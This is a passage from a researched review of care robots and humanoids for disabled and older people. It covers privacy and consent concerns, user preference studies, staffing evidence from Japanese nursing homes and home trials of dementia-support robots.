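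The Sparrows argued that a robot can only imitate concern, so anyone who feels cared for by one is mistaken. One possible reply comes from disabled writers such as Jenny Morris, who argued that the idea of "caring" has led others to see disabled people as powerless. Someone who wants help with their trousers may not want affection too, and a hoist has no feelings, yet it doesn't deceive anyone. The Sparrows' point does apply to a robot that tells people it is worried about them, but developers can leave such phrases out.

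The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe objects more broadly that care is a relationship, not a set of tasks. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on this idea in a survey of 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The caregivers were most positive about robots for deliveries and heavy physical work, and less positive about robots for tasks that need close personal interaction. Giving robots only the deliveries and heavy physical work would suit people who can direct their own support, but it would help many people with an intellectual or psychosocial disability less, because their relationship with a worker is often the main part of their support.

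Shannon Vallor adds that caring for someone can teach the carer empathy. Voinea and Wangmo agree, but they note that too much strain can exhaust a carer's empathy, and a robot could relieve some of that strain. In any case, disabled people have no duty to need help so that others can improve their own characters.

### Who can see into the bathroom?

The woman in *WeHelp* disliked getting help from a stranger. If a robot is operated remotely, a stranger could still watch her in the bathroom, and she wouldn't be able to see them. Sandoval reports that Neo's operator can see whatever the robot does in the house, and that 1X records the process. If an operator had to step in for 10% of the 50 minutes of bodily care in the hypothetical morning visit, strangers would watch about 30 hours of one person's intimate care a year.

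In the survey by Yang and colleagues, about a third of respondents raised concerns about security or trust even when the robot was only watering plants or bringing in the post.

Some protections are fairly simple. A manufacturer could fit a shutter that visibly covers the cameras, let users meet and refuse operators, and ask for separate consent before using recordings for training. The robot can also send or store less data. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study of a robot that monitored a bathroom for falls. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming when the older person asked, while caregivers saw observation as part of their duty. The findings led to software that analyses the movement of a person's joints instead of storing camera images.

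These protections have drawbacks. If operators are kept out of the bathroom, they can't help when someone may be stuck on the toilet. The company would have to send a person to the house or limit the robot to tasks that don't require the client to undress. Withdrawing consent also has limits, because a company can delete a recording but can't easily remove what a robot policy has already learned from it.

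### Misplaced trust in a human-like robot

Any robot with a camera and a remote operator raises these privacy problems, but a human form adds other problems. Lemaignan and colleagues argue that a humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures can win people's trust before it has proved reliable, because people respond to them much as they would to another person's. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) also expect people to credit humanoids with understanding that the robots may lack. If a humanoid nods when someone mentions a sore shoulder, that person may reasonably assume it will lift them differently, even though the nod could be a stock gesture.

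Lemaignan and colleagues fear that people will then wait too long to step in when a robot malfunctions. They also describe a "consent illusion". A humanoid films people while it makes eye contact with them, so someone who chats to it can seem to have agreed to being recorded, even though nobody asked them.

Neither paper measured this effect during care, but an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the same policy on a humanoid and on a plain wheeled robot with two arms, and ask users to predict how many of each robot's next ten attempts would succeed. If users overestimated the humanoid's successes by more, its appearance would be the likely cause.

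Human-like features can also be useful. Liu and colleagues don't think humanoids need a realistic face, but they want them to have a head that turns, partly because it shows what the robot is attending to. That would help someone who is waiting for the robot to touch them. Lemaignan and colleagues want designers to make a robot's limits and uncertainties plain. A warning that the robot has failed in three of its 20 attempts with this kind of sleeve would be far more useful than a nod.

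### Consent and intellectual disability

Dignity and control are harder to protect when the user has trouble giving instructions. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, calls it a misconception that disabled people can't make sound decisions for themselves. Under Article 12 of the UN convention, disabled people have the same legal capacity as others, and countries must give them access to any support they need to use it. The convention's definition of communication includes plain language, touch and communication devices, so a robot that accepts only a spoken yes or no would exclude some of the people the convention protects.

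The robot could offer a choice by showing two pictures, or by holding up a towel and a toothbrush. It would also have to recognise refusals without words, since someone may refuse by turning their head away, stiffening or pushing the flannel aside. A worker who knows the person will understand these signs, but they differ from person to person, so the robot would have to learn them from the person and from people who know them well. If it is in doubt, it should assume the answer is no. It would then stop more often than necessary, which is annoying but much better than washing someone against their will.

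A yes can be misleading too. Some people with an intellectual disability agree to whatever a person in authority suggests, perhaps because others have seldom respected their refusals. The robot can check for this by asking the question both ways. If someone says yes to washing now and to leaving it until later, the robot doesn't have consent for either.

Persuasion is probably the hardest case. A good worker may encourage someone who hasn't showered for a week to do so. But a robot doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and could ask 40 times. Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence when people get support with decisions. A sensible rule might let the robot ask twice, then require it to leave the person alone and contact a worker they trust. The person's support plan could set the limit.

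Little of the research on control helps with these questions, because the participants could explain their preferences in questionnaires or interviews. Including people with limited speech will take more preparation, because Article 15 of the convention forbids scientific experiments on people without their free consent. Before testing whether a robot understands when someone refuses a wash, researchers would need a reliable way for that person to agree to the trial and to leave it partway through.

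## Do disabled and older people want a humanoid?

Many disabled and older people would accept practical help from a robot, but they disagree about whether it should look like a person. In 2025, members of a panel who knew care robots well all rejected the idea of a humanoid. In a Norwegian study from the same year, wheelchair users who had met one mostly liked it. In the two online studies that most directly compared a humanoid with other machines, participants slightly preferred the other machines.

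### One humanoid or several devices?

Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025), in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, showed people pictures of a humanoid helping older people with eight tasks at home, each beside a picture of a single-task device doing the same job, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. In the first study, 40 people chose which machine they would rather have in their home. In the second, 36 other people ranked the two and could reject either.

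| Task | Humanoid | Single-task device | Either | Neither | More first choices in the second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 | Device |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 | Humanoid |
| Medication | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 | Device |
| Navigation | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 | Device |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 | Device |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 | Humanoid |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 | Device |
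| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | Humanoid |
| One humanoid or a set of devices | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 | Device |

The last row comes from a separate question about overall preference. In the first study, 45% preferred the devices and 37.5% the humanoid. In the second, 58.3% preferred the devices and 36.5% the humanoid. Across both studies, 39 people preferred the devices and 28 the humanoid. If people had no real preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that people prefer the devices.

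Some results for individual tasks are much clearer. People preferred the device by about three to one for stairs, navigation and vacuuming. People in the second study also rated it significantly higher for those three tasks and for medication. More people preferred the humanoid for dressing, cooking and laundry in both studies, but the ratings for those tasks did not differ significantly.

Familiarity may explain much of this pattern. For the four tasks where the device clearly did better, the pictures showed products people can already buy. For dressing, cooking and laundry, they showed robot arms based on current research. The cooking arm was also holding a sharp utensil, and one participant called it "a little scary".

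The picture for stairs put the humanoid at a disadvantage because it showed the robot carrying a person, which no humanoid company had explored. Participants were therefore comparing a stairlift with a largely speculative use of a robot. "I would absolutely not in a million years want this," one wrote. Others feared that the robot would trip or run out of battery on the way up.

Dressing is the most relevant task on which the humanoid beat the other robot, since it takes ten minutes of the hypothetical morning visit. But in the second study, people said they would rather have a human than either robot for dressing, eating and cooking. They were also significantly more worried about privacy when the humanoid did the dressing, and one participant said its blank face looked like a security camera.

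Neither study selected participants for disability. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and averaged about 40 years old in the first study and 38 in the second. They saw AI-generated pictures, which give little idea of what it is like to share a bedroom with a moving machine as tall as an adult. They were also told to assume that every robot had been "extensively tested" and "approved by the FDA", and several said this was why they trusted the humanoid.

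The studies also don't show whether people objected to the humanoid's form or to its generality. It was the only general-purpose robot on offer, so someone who chose the devices may have disliked its body or may have thought one machine couldn't do everything well. Participants gave both kinds of reason. Some called the humanoid bulky, and one thought it wasteful to use one for a single basic task. Participants still slightly preferred the devices when asked about all the tasks together, although the argument from task variety implies that they would prefer the humanoid.

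People responded more favorably to humanoids that companies already make. Participants saw marketing pictures of 1X's Neo, Figure's 02 and Tesla's Optimus doing chores, and generally agreed that the robots would be useful and safe and that they would feel comfortable having one at home. Tastes varied a lot, though. One person called Neo "sleek", while another thought it looked like a human dressed up as a robot.

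### The panel that said no

Radka and colleagues report asking six disabled people on a panel at a 2025 workshop on caregiving robots whether they would like a humanoid to help with everyday tasks. All six said no. Several had serious concerns about safety, and one said "that would be creepy".

The programme of the *Enhancing Independence with Physical Caregiving Robots Workshop* lists five care recipients and one caregiver, Jane Evans, on that panel. The line-up may have changed on the day, or the paper may have counted her among the disabled panellists.

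Six people can't show what most disabled people think. Even in a random sample, six refusals out of six would be compatible with up to 39% of disabled people wanting a humanoid. The sample was far from random, since Henry Evans, Benjamin Howe and Jonathan Ko had all helped with research on other kinds of robot, and the panellists probably heard each other's answers. But Evans, Howe and Ko had used robots at home for help they needed, experience that the online participants lacked.

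One panellist said that building assistive robots as humanoids would be like making cars driverless by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat. Engineers instead connect a computer to the steering and brakes. Similarly, a motor can open a door without a hand on the handle. The comparison works less well for jars, buttons and dropped phones, which won't have motors of their own. A wheeled robot with arms could still pick those up, so the comparison is a better argument against human form than against general-purpose robots.

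A larger group came to a similar view in the summer of 2026, at a week-long seminar in Germany on assistive robots in the home. According to TU Dortmund's *ihri@Schloss Dagstuhl*, the participants favoured combining simple, reliable, easily repaired robots with changes to the home, such as automatic doors, over using complex, fragile humanoids. They pointed out that disabled people are already experts at adapting their surroundings. This advice suits homeowners better than tenants, who may not be allowed to install automatic doors.

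The seminar included people with experience of disability, but it was mainly a meeting of researchers. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Towards Physically Assistive Robots in the Home* lists 43 participants, most from universities. Three came from Hello Robot and Kinova, which sell non-humanoid robots. Cakmak helped organise the seminar and Layne attended, so its conclusion isn't independent of their study.

### Disabled people who liked a humanoid

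The best evidence in favour of humanoids comes from a Norwegian study, *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (Sørensen, 2025). Nine wheelchair users, aged 27 to 78, met EVE, a wheeled humanoid made by 1X, in a hospital room furnished as a flat. Eight of them had a spinal cord injury and one had muscular dystrophy. The robot put rubbish in the bin, lowered a blind and poured crisps into a bowl.

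EVE then brought each person a drink in the way they had asked for. One woman wanted a wineglass because she could hold it by the stem. A man who couldn't move his arms wanted a glass with a straw placed in a stand on his wheelchair. An operator in the next room was controlling EVE, but it seemed to be working by itself, and the participants didn't learn about the operator until the study ended. In a final part, they openly called an operator for help with a task they chose. One asked the robot to scratch the back of his head.

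Eight of the nine participants appreciated EVE's human-like appearance, though most didn't want it to look any more human. One man said it was easier to meet a robot that looked somewhat like a person than one that didn't at all. Another found EVE scary, but wanted it to have a more human mask and hair. About half thought it was too big. EVE is 186 centimetres tall and weighs 80 kilograms, whereas 1X's newer Neo is 168 centimetres tall, according to Sandoval, so the company has partly addressed that complaint.

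Participants wanted the robot mostly for practical jobs, above all picking up dropped things and fetching drinks. Those who had help with personal care said it could never completely replace their human carers. One man, who had home nurses, wouldn't want a robot to help him in the bathroom. But a woman with round-the-clock care said she felt as if she were at work whenever her assistants were there, because she had to be pleasant to them. She thought she could relax more easily around a robot.

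These people liked the idea of a humanoid helper, but Sørensen didn't offer them another robot for comparison. Samuel Kunz's four-legged robot has fetched drinks and picked up litter in his home, so the jobs they wanted most don't require a human shape. Opinions on legs differed. Some wanted a smaller robot that could climb stairs, while one man thought wheels were better in a home already adapted for a wheelchair.

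The group was probably more enthusiastic than most. Health workers suggested possible participants, seven of the nine had already watched videos of EVE in an earlier study, and all nine considered themselves better than average with technology. The study also excluded people whose cognitive or language difficulties would make it hard to command the robot or answer questions. The most favourable evidence therefore leaves out the preferences of people with an intellectual disability, as do the panel's objections.

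Other disabled people have doubts about assistive robots of any shape. For *Exploring Barriers and Enablers for the Intention to Use Assistive Robotics*, Frennert, Persson and colleagues (2026) held interviews and workshops with 39 people with spinal cord injuries in Sweden and Spain, as well as relatives and health professionals. The discussions covered assistive robots in general and wearable robotic arms and fingers. Participants liked the prospect of doing more for themselves but were unsure whether the robots would be safe, affordable and worth the trouble. A humanoid would have to overcome the same doubts, which were similar in both countries even though Swedish participants relied more on paid assistants and Spanish ones on their families.

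### What older people and care staff ask for

Surveys of older people rarely ask about humanoids, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Cowen (2026), in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*, quotes a survey in which Bertrand Achou and colleagues asked 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 to choose between two imaginary nursing homes that differed in only one way. In one, humans gave all the care. In the other, robots and information technology did a large share of one kind of care, either communication, monitoring or help with moving. Respondents chose the home with the technology 65% of the time, and on average they would pay 8% more for it.

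That seems to contradict *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026), which reported that most people say no when asked whether they want a robot to care for them. But the Japanese respondents were accepting a robot for one part of their care, with humans doing the rest. They most wanted help with moving and least wanted help with communication. Someone could consistently want a robot to lift them but a person to talk to. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes another Japanese survey, in which people were open to home-care robots as long as they could count on privacy, safety and trust.

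In October 2026, researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea presented surveys of what older people and care staff want from robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that the 104 older people in one survey, all living in the community, were most interested in safety. About 33% wanted safety checks while they used the toilet or bathed. Nearly 31% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night, and the same share wanted help with problems such as leaving the gas on or wandering. The top three answers differed by only about two people, so their order means little.

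The 115 nursing home workers in another survey had different priorities. They most wanted help with moving people, which they also rated as their heaviest burden, at 72 points out of 100. The most popular single function, chosen by 39%, was walking beside someone and supporting them to prevent falls.

The older people and the workers want rather different machines. A sensor and an automatic gas valve could meet some of the older people's wishes without a robot. The workers need something strong that can touch people safely, but nearly 32% of the older people worried about a robot touching their body. A home that bought robots only to suit its staff might therefore find that a third of residents didn't want to be touched by them. Among the older people, 41% also expected robots to be hard to use, and 30% feared that fewer people would visit them.

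*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid guided older people, aged 76 on average, as they walked. Many said they enjoyed it. They also seemed to have less negative attitudes to robots than the participants in an earlier study, who were 25 on average. But most of the older group were women and the younger group was more mixed, so age may not explain the difference. People who enjoy a short walk with a robot may also still not want it in the bathroom every morning.

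### Would people change their minds after using one?

Some people change their minds about a robot's appearance. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes research by Momotaz Begum, a roboticist at the University of New Hampshire, who asked older people in memory care what kind of robot they would like at home. Many preferred something like a pet and thought Stretch looked like a coat hanger. Begum says her team learned over time that "the look doesn't matter". Brenda Marquis first asked about a robotic dog, but she and her husband now have a Stretch at home.

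If people do stop caring how a robot looks, the cases for and against humanoids both weaken. People who now find a humanoid creepy might get used to it, and those who like its face might stop noticing it. Usefulness, noise and the space it takes up would then matter more. But Begum's remark is a researcher's impression, and her team had been working with a robot that has no human body.

The Norwegian wheelchair users expected more from EVE after meeting it. One wanted it to take his walking frame back indoors after he got into his car, and another wanted it to operate his car lift. They weren't put off when it dropped an object. But a person was controlling the robot and supplying its understanding of speech and objects. An autonomous robot would make more mistakes, which might disappoint people who had seen the human-controlled one. Aaron Edsinger, who runs Hello Robot, the maker of Stretch,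 argues that a human shape also raises expectations too high. He sells a rival product, but the Norwegian results give his argument some support.

First impressions are a poor guide to long-term use. Frennert and colleagues note that people often abandon assistive technology after they get it. The best evidence would come from lending disabled people a humanoid and a two-armed wheeled robot for a month each, in random order and with the same software, then asking which they want to keep. If 70% of disabled people preferred one of the two, a trial with about 50 people would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting that preference.

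## What happened when robots entered care homes and private homes?

Japanese nursing homes that bought bed monitors and lifting aids did not lose jobs overall, and may have found it easier to keep staff. Evidence about humanoids is much weaker. Most humanoids in care settings have talked, sung or led exercises, often for a week or less. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a humanoid washed, dressed or lifted people as part of their everyday care.

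### Robots and jobs in Japanese nursing homes

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), the strongest study of how robots affect care workers, uses a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. Of these homes, 26% had at least one robot. About 15% had monitors that detect when someone gets out of bed or falls. Nearly 8% had lifting aids, some of which the worker wears, and 5% had machines that help residents move around, bathe or use the toilet. Only 3% had communication robots. A few of those may have had a human shape, but the survey had no category for humanoids, so the study doesn't test them.

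Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. Homes that bought robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, and some may have bought them because they couldn't find staff. The researchers needed something that led some homes to buy robots but had no other effect on their staffing.

They used government subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures (its regional governments) began paying part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen or about $1,000. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots than others, from none to 1.16 per nursing home. Economists call a nudge like this an instrumental variable. The calculation is

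effect of robots = staffing difference linked to the subsidies ÷ difference in robot ownership linked to the subsidies.

One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points. The study's estimates imply that one more planned robot was also associated with about 12% more care workers. Dividing 0.12 by 0.43 gives 0.28, or 28% more care workers in a home that got a robot because of the subsidy.

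| Difference in homes with robots | Simple comparison | Using the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more | 26% more |
| Managers who report trouble keeping staff | 2 percentage points fewer | 26 percentage points fewer |

All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time or temporary and have fewer benefits. The number of regular staff fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues write that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12. But their model uses logarithms, so its coefficient of 1.062 means almost three times as many.

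### How far to trust the 28%

A 28% increase would mean about 12 more care workers in the average home, which is a lot to expect from a subsidy of at most $1,000 per robot. The homes were already nearly full, and their revenue grew no faster after they got robots, so it is hard to see how they would have paid for 12 more full-time workers. They may have replaced full-time posts with several part-time ones. The survey didn't record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that the total amount of work may not have changed.

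The method also assumes that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots. The money came from a wider fund for improving care, so a prefecture that subsidised robots might also have helped its nursing homes in other ways. The researchers accounted for other subsidies, including those for recruiting workers, and found that prefectures with and without robot subsidies had similar labour markets. These checks make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

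The survey also covers different homes each year, so the researchers couldn't compare the same home before and after it bought a robot. A summary from their university, Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, describes them as comparing "staffing trends", which a single year of data can't show.

Earlier versions of the research reached different conclusions, which is perhaps the best reason for caution. Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (2020), an abstract for a talk by the same team, also used 2017 data and the subsidies. It reported little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. A later version, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, found more non-regular staff but lower monthly wages for regular nurses, which the researchers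 thought might reflect easier work. The results seem to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's follow-up study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, uses surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022 and gives a more believable figure. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Residents of homes with more robots also had fewer bed sores and were restrained less often. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more. These are correlations, and better-run homes may simply have bought more robots.

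Lee told Engineers Ireland that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less demand for experienced staff. That would be worrying in disability support, where a worker may have spent years learning how one person communicates.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that simple care robots did not reduce the number of jobs in Japanese nursing homes, but weak evidence that the robots created many.

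### A care home that gave up its robots

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes robots that made more work for staff. He spent seven months in a nursing home called Sakura, watching how people gave care before, during and after six-week trials of three robots. He also spent three months with engineers running a large government project on care robots.

| Robot | Intended use | What went wrong |
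|---|---|---|
| Hug, a lifting machine | Moving residents without hurting workers' backs | It got in residents' way, and workers preferred to lift by hand |
| Paro, a robotic seal | Comfort and company | One resident became too attached to it and was distressed |
| Pepper, a small humanoid | Leading exercises | Residents couldn't see it properly or hear its high voice |

Hug's failure is the most surprising. Marshall's (2023) *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan* reports that 86% of the staff had back pain, and that each resident who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day. But in AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for an association of anthropologists who study ageing, Wright says that workers wanted to care with their own hands. One thought that Hug moved people "like a piece of luggage". *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025), a critique of common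 arguments for automation, reports that residents also disliked Hug because it was uncomfortable.

The robots also created unplanned work. Staff had to clean, store, update and move them, which left less time to talk to residents. Wright told the BBC that staff used the robots less and less because they were too busy. The home's director decided that none of the three saved enough time to be worth keeping.

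Wright blames what he calls "algorithmic care", which treats care as a series of separate physical and verbal steps. On that view, lifting is just moving a body, so a machine can take it over without affecting anything else. But the workers saw lifting as part of their relationship with the resident. A general-purpose robot could do more of the steps, but that would not solve this problem.

They weren't against technology, though. The home already used iPads for its records and later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the workers didn't want.

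Staff opinions may also have hidden some of the benefits to residents. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, reviewed Wright's book from a disability perspective and argues that Paro may have worked better than Wright and the staff indicated. Some residents welcomed the seal, and the objections came mainly from staff. This matters for disability support, where someone who directs their own assistants could keep a robot the assistants disliked or turn down one the assistants wanted.

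### Why the survey and the ethnography differ

The main reason is probably that they looked at different machines. More than half of the homes with robots in the 2017 survey had monitors, which can save a worker a trip down the corridor. Wright studied Hug, Paro and Pepper. Only 3.3% of all the homes surveyed had a lifting machine that stands apart from the worker, as Hug does, and even fewer had a communication robot like Paro or Pepper.

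The survey may also leave out failures, because a home that tried a robot and returned it would probably be counted as having none. The book cites a 2019 survey in which only about 10% of more than 9,000 elder-care facilities had introduced any care robot, and Wright thinks actual use was lower.

Managers seem to be more enthusiastic about robots than the people who work with them. Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 nursing-home managers about robots in 2020, and 72% agreed that monitors relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey that the paper cites, only 42% of workers who had used monitors said the machines reduced their psychological burden, though the questions weren't identical.

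Both findings could be true of the same home. If someone has to charge, clean and move the robots, a manager may hire another part-timer, and a survey would record that as robots increasing employment. The fall in reported retention problems suggests that this extra work isn't the whole explanation. But the fall is based on managers' reports, and the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 50 percentage points.

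### Robots for people with dementia at home

A University of New Hampshire project has kept robots in private homes for much longer than most trials. Its robots move around the home and use cameras and door sensors to give reminders and alerts to people with dementia. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reported that five families were taking part for about six months each. One robot suggested a walk when the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit (18°C). Another household wanted an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a broken hip, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night.

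Brian and Brenda Marquis, the couple with a Stretch at home, are both 59, according to ABC News. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Brenda, who uses a powered wheelchair, looks after him and turned to robots after struggling to find enough home-care workers. The robot, which they call Robbie, comes out of the hallway several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, shows him a video on its screen if he says yes, and reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

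One participant in the project asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, then found it intrusive. He felt he already knew what to do, and the reminder was starting to affect his sense of independence. The robot did what he asked, so a success rate would have counted each reminder as a success. This suggests that someone should check regularly whether the person still wants each kind of help.

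UNH (2026) reported in September that the robot had been through a series of home tests and that participants found it reliable, easy to use and helpful in reducing carers' stress. It gave no figures. It also wrote that the robot "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts, which is an uncomfortable way to describe helping someone who may have good reasons to ignore a prompt.

The researchers plan a randomised trial, which should show whether the robots reduce carers' work. As of November 2025, graduate students were maintaining the prototype, and the team was still adapting its software to each family. A company would struggle to give thousands of customers that much attention.

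In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) sent a social robot to nine people with dementia for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses activities and discussion to keep people mentally active. Participants completed nearly half of the sessions. The researchers consider this higher than the usual rate when a family carer leads the therapy, but relatives often had to help start the session. The robot may therefore have saved families the work of learning and leading the therapy while still requiring someone to be at home.

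### Humanoids in care homes and day centres

A study in California should show what happens after the novelty of a humanoid wears off. UC Davis Health's *UC Davis launches first long-term U.S. study led by nurses* describes a plan to follow up to 25 memory-care residents for a year while they live alongside Abi, a companion robot. Abi chats, sings and plays simple games but does no physical care. The researchers will observe daily life and listen to staff and families, so they may learn a lot about how people use Abi. Without a comparison group that has no robot, however, they will find it hard to tell whether Abi made anyone less lonely. They have not published results yet.

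A centre for older people in Beijing opened in March 2026 and had used 43 robots by late April, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing facility successfully conducts robot trial of smart eldercare* (2026). About ten had gone back for changes after users commented on them. The centre withdrew a life-size humanoid within days because almost nobody used it. The robot had cost more than 600,000 yuan (about $87,000), looked like the eleventh-century poet Su Dongpo, and could recite verse and talk about food.

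One 80-year-old visitor loved it, but the centre's operator said most people tried it once and found that it didn't meet any real need. Meanwhile, three massage robots were fully booked every day, and one therapist could supervise three or four devices at a time.

The Su Dongpo robot was humanoid but not general-purpose, so its failure shows little about how people would respond to a humanoid that could make the bed. Comparing it with the massage robots does suggest that a human shape can't make up for a lack of useful skills. Massage was heavily subsidised, at 68 yuan an hour, so full bookings don't show that people would pay the real cost.

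The centre's experience is only partly relevant to support work. Its visitors could generally get there by themselves, and it has published no measurements of their health or independence. A representative of the company that supplies the robots said that the most requested kind, which gives close physical help, was not yet widely used because of safety concerns.

Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private care homes in Japan, agreed to buy 300 million yen of shares in the humanoid manufacturer Donut Robotics, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Charm Care had been trying out Donut's humanoid, cinnamon, since July 2026. The robot is about 170 centimetres tall and walks on two legs. It can already patrol a building, and the companies want to teach it to help with nurse calls.

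The press release says that residents responded positively but doesn't give the number of residents, the hours the robot worked, how often it fell or needed help, or any effect on staff time. Charm Care now has a financial interest in the robot's success. Answering nurse calls would be a better test than patrolling, because residents call for many reasons. If someone needs the toilet and the robot can only fetch a worker, sending it first may delay help.

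### What humanoids in care have mostly done

These cases are fairly typical of the research. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies published up to April 2025. The robots were most often used for social interaction (23 studies) and cognitive training (15), followed by encouraging physical activity (11) and supporting daily life (8). The most common robots were Pepper and then Nao, both social robots.

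Of the 55 studies that reported a duration, 30 lasted a week or less, and only four lasted more than 24 weeks. More than half of all studies had 25 participants or fewer, and four were randomised trials. Many older people enjoyed using the robots, and some studies reported better moods, but benefits sometimes faded or did not appear over a longer period.

The effect on staff was mixed, as in Japan. Some studies suggested that humanoids could reduce carers' workload, while others found that carers had more to do because they had to help people use the robot. Most systems still relied on a person to start them, watch for danger or deal with the unexpected. Problems included a robot that switched itself on at night and, more seriously, medication errors.

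Cui and colleagues point out that this research does not match people's needs, which include help with feeding, toileting, bathing and changing position. They excluded studies that only developed hardware or software, so their review leaves out some engineering work on lifting, but experiments with mannequins would not have filled the gap. The review shows that people can get on well with a humanoid for a few days, but it provides very little evidence about whether one can do a support worker's job.

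### Trials with younger disabled people

Trials with disabled adults of working age are rare. The home trials of feeding arms and of Samuel Kunz's four-legged robot each involved one or two people, nearly all of whom could direct a robot in detail. The Marquises are also under 60, although their robot comes from a project on ageing. This research includes almost no people with an intellectual disability.

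One small exception comes from a shared house in Cornwall, England. TSA's *Anthropomorphic Assistive Robot Alleviates Pressure on Adult Social Care* (2024) describes four men with learning disabilities, aged 28 to 52, who used a talking robot called GenieConnect for four weeks. They helped choose the reminders, which covered eye drops, brushing their teeth, drinking water and tidying shared rooms. Before the trial, each man needed continual reminders from a support worker.

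The robot's maker, Service Robotics, reported a 50% improvement in one man's medication routine and a 33% improvement in another's personal hygiene. It published no counts, so the first figure could mean he remembered three doses instead of two. The trial had no comparison group and lasted only four weeks, so novelty could explain much of the change.

Still, this trial dealt with the kind of help many people with an intellectual disability want. A support worker said a prompt was sometimes easier to accept from something other than a person, and staff could spend their time with the men on other things. One man cut down from 20 cigarettes a day to three a week, and had stopped four weeks after the trial.

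The men also felt compelled to do what the robot told them. That is welcome if it gets someone to take eye drops they have chosen to take, but a provider could use the same influence to get people to bed early for the convenience of staff. The robot in the trial did not need to be humanoid or able to pick anything up, so the results support using much simpler machines.

### Do labour shortages make robots necessary?

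Riek and Irani reject the argument, often made by companies and governments, that a shortage of workers justifies care robots. They say that shortages rarely have technological causes, and blame low pay, heavy workloads, the cost of childcare and tight public budgets. Robots fix none of these, and spending on them can replace spending on recruitment and training.

Pay in Japan supports their case. In 2017, care workers there earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% above the average minimum wage, even though the ratio of job offers to applicants was about twice the national average. In the United States, the $499 a month that 1X charges for Neo would fund a raise of about $3.84 an hour, before payroll taxes, for a worker who supports someone 30 hours a week. That is 21% of the median support worker's wage. Such a raise might do more to keep a good worker than a robot that folds laundry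 would.

But higher pay alone may not end the shortage. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) reports that median full-time pay in German elder care rose by 61.6% between 2014 and 2024, compared with 43.1% across health and nursing care, yet the shortage continued. The raises may still have helped, because demand for care was also growing and the shortage might have been worse without them.

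Marshall also disputes Wright's claim that higher wages would ease Japan's shortage of care workers. Many of these workers are married women whose household tax bill rises if they earn more than a set amount. More than 60% of housewives say they would like to work more but don't because of the tax rules, and a slightly higher wage wouldn't change that. Marshall's point still supports Riek and Irani's broader argument, because changing the tax rules would address the shortage without robots.

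Riek and Irani also doubt that robots will only assist workers and never replace them. They describe staff at a bank and perfumers at a fragrance company who worked with AI tools for a year and found that they had helped automate key parts of their own jobs. So far, the Japanese nursing homes show no such loss of jobs, but most of their robots could do very little of a care worker's job. A robot that could do most of a morning visit might have a different effect. The growth in non-regular jobs fits another of Riek and Irani's warnings, that the new jobs around robots may not be better ones.

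Their argument is weakest for someone who has no worker today. Better pay and training take time, and a robot can help that person in the meantime, even if low pay caused the shortage. But a staff shortage alone does not justify buying one, because a robot that needs a lot of attention is hardest to use where workers have the least time.
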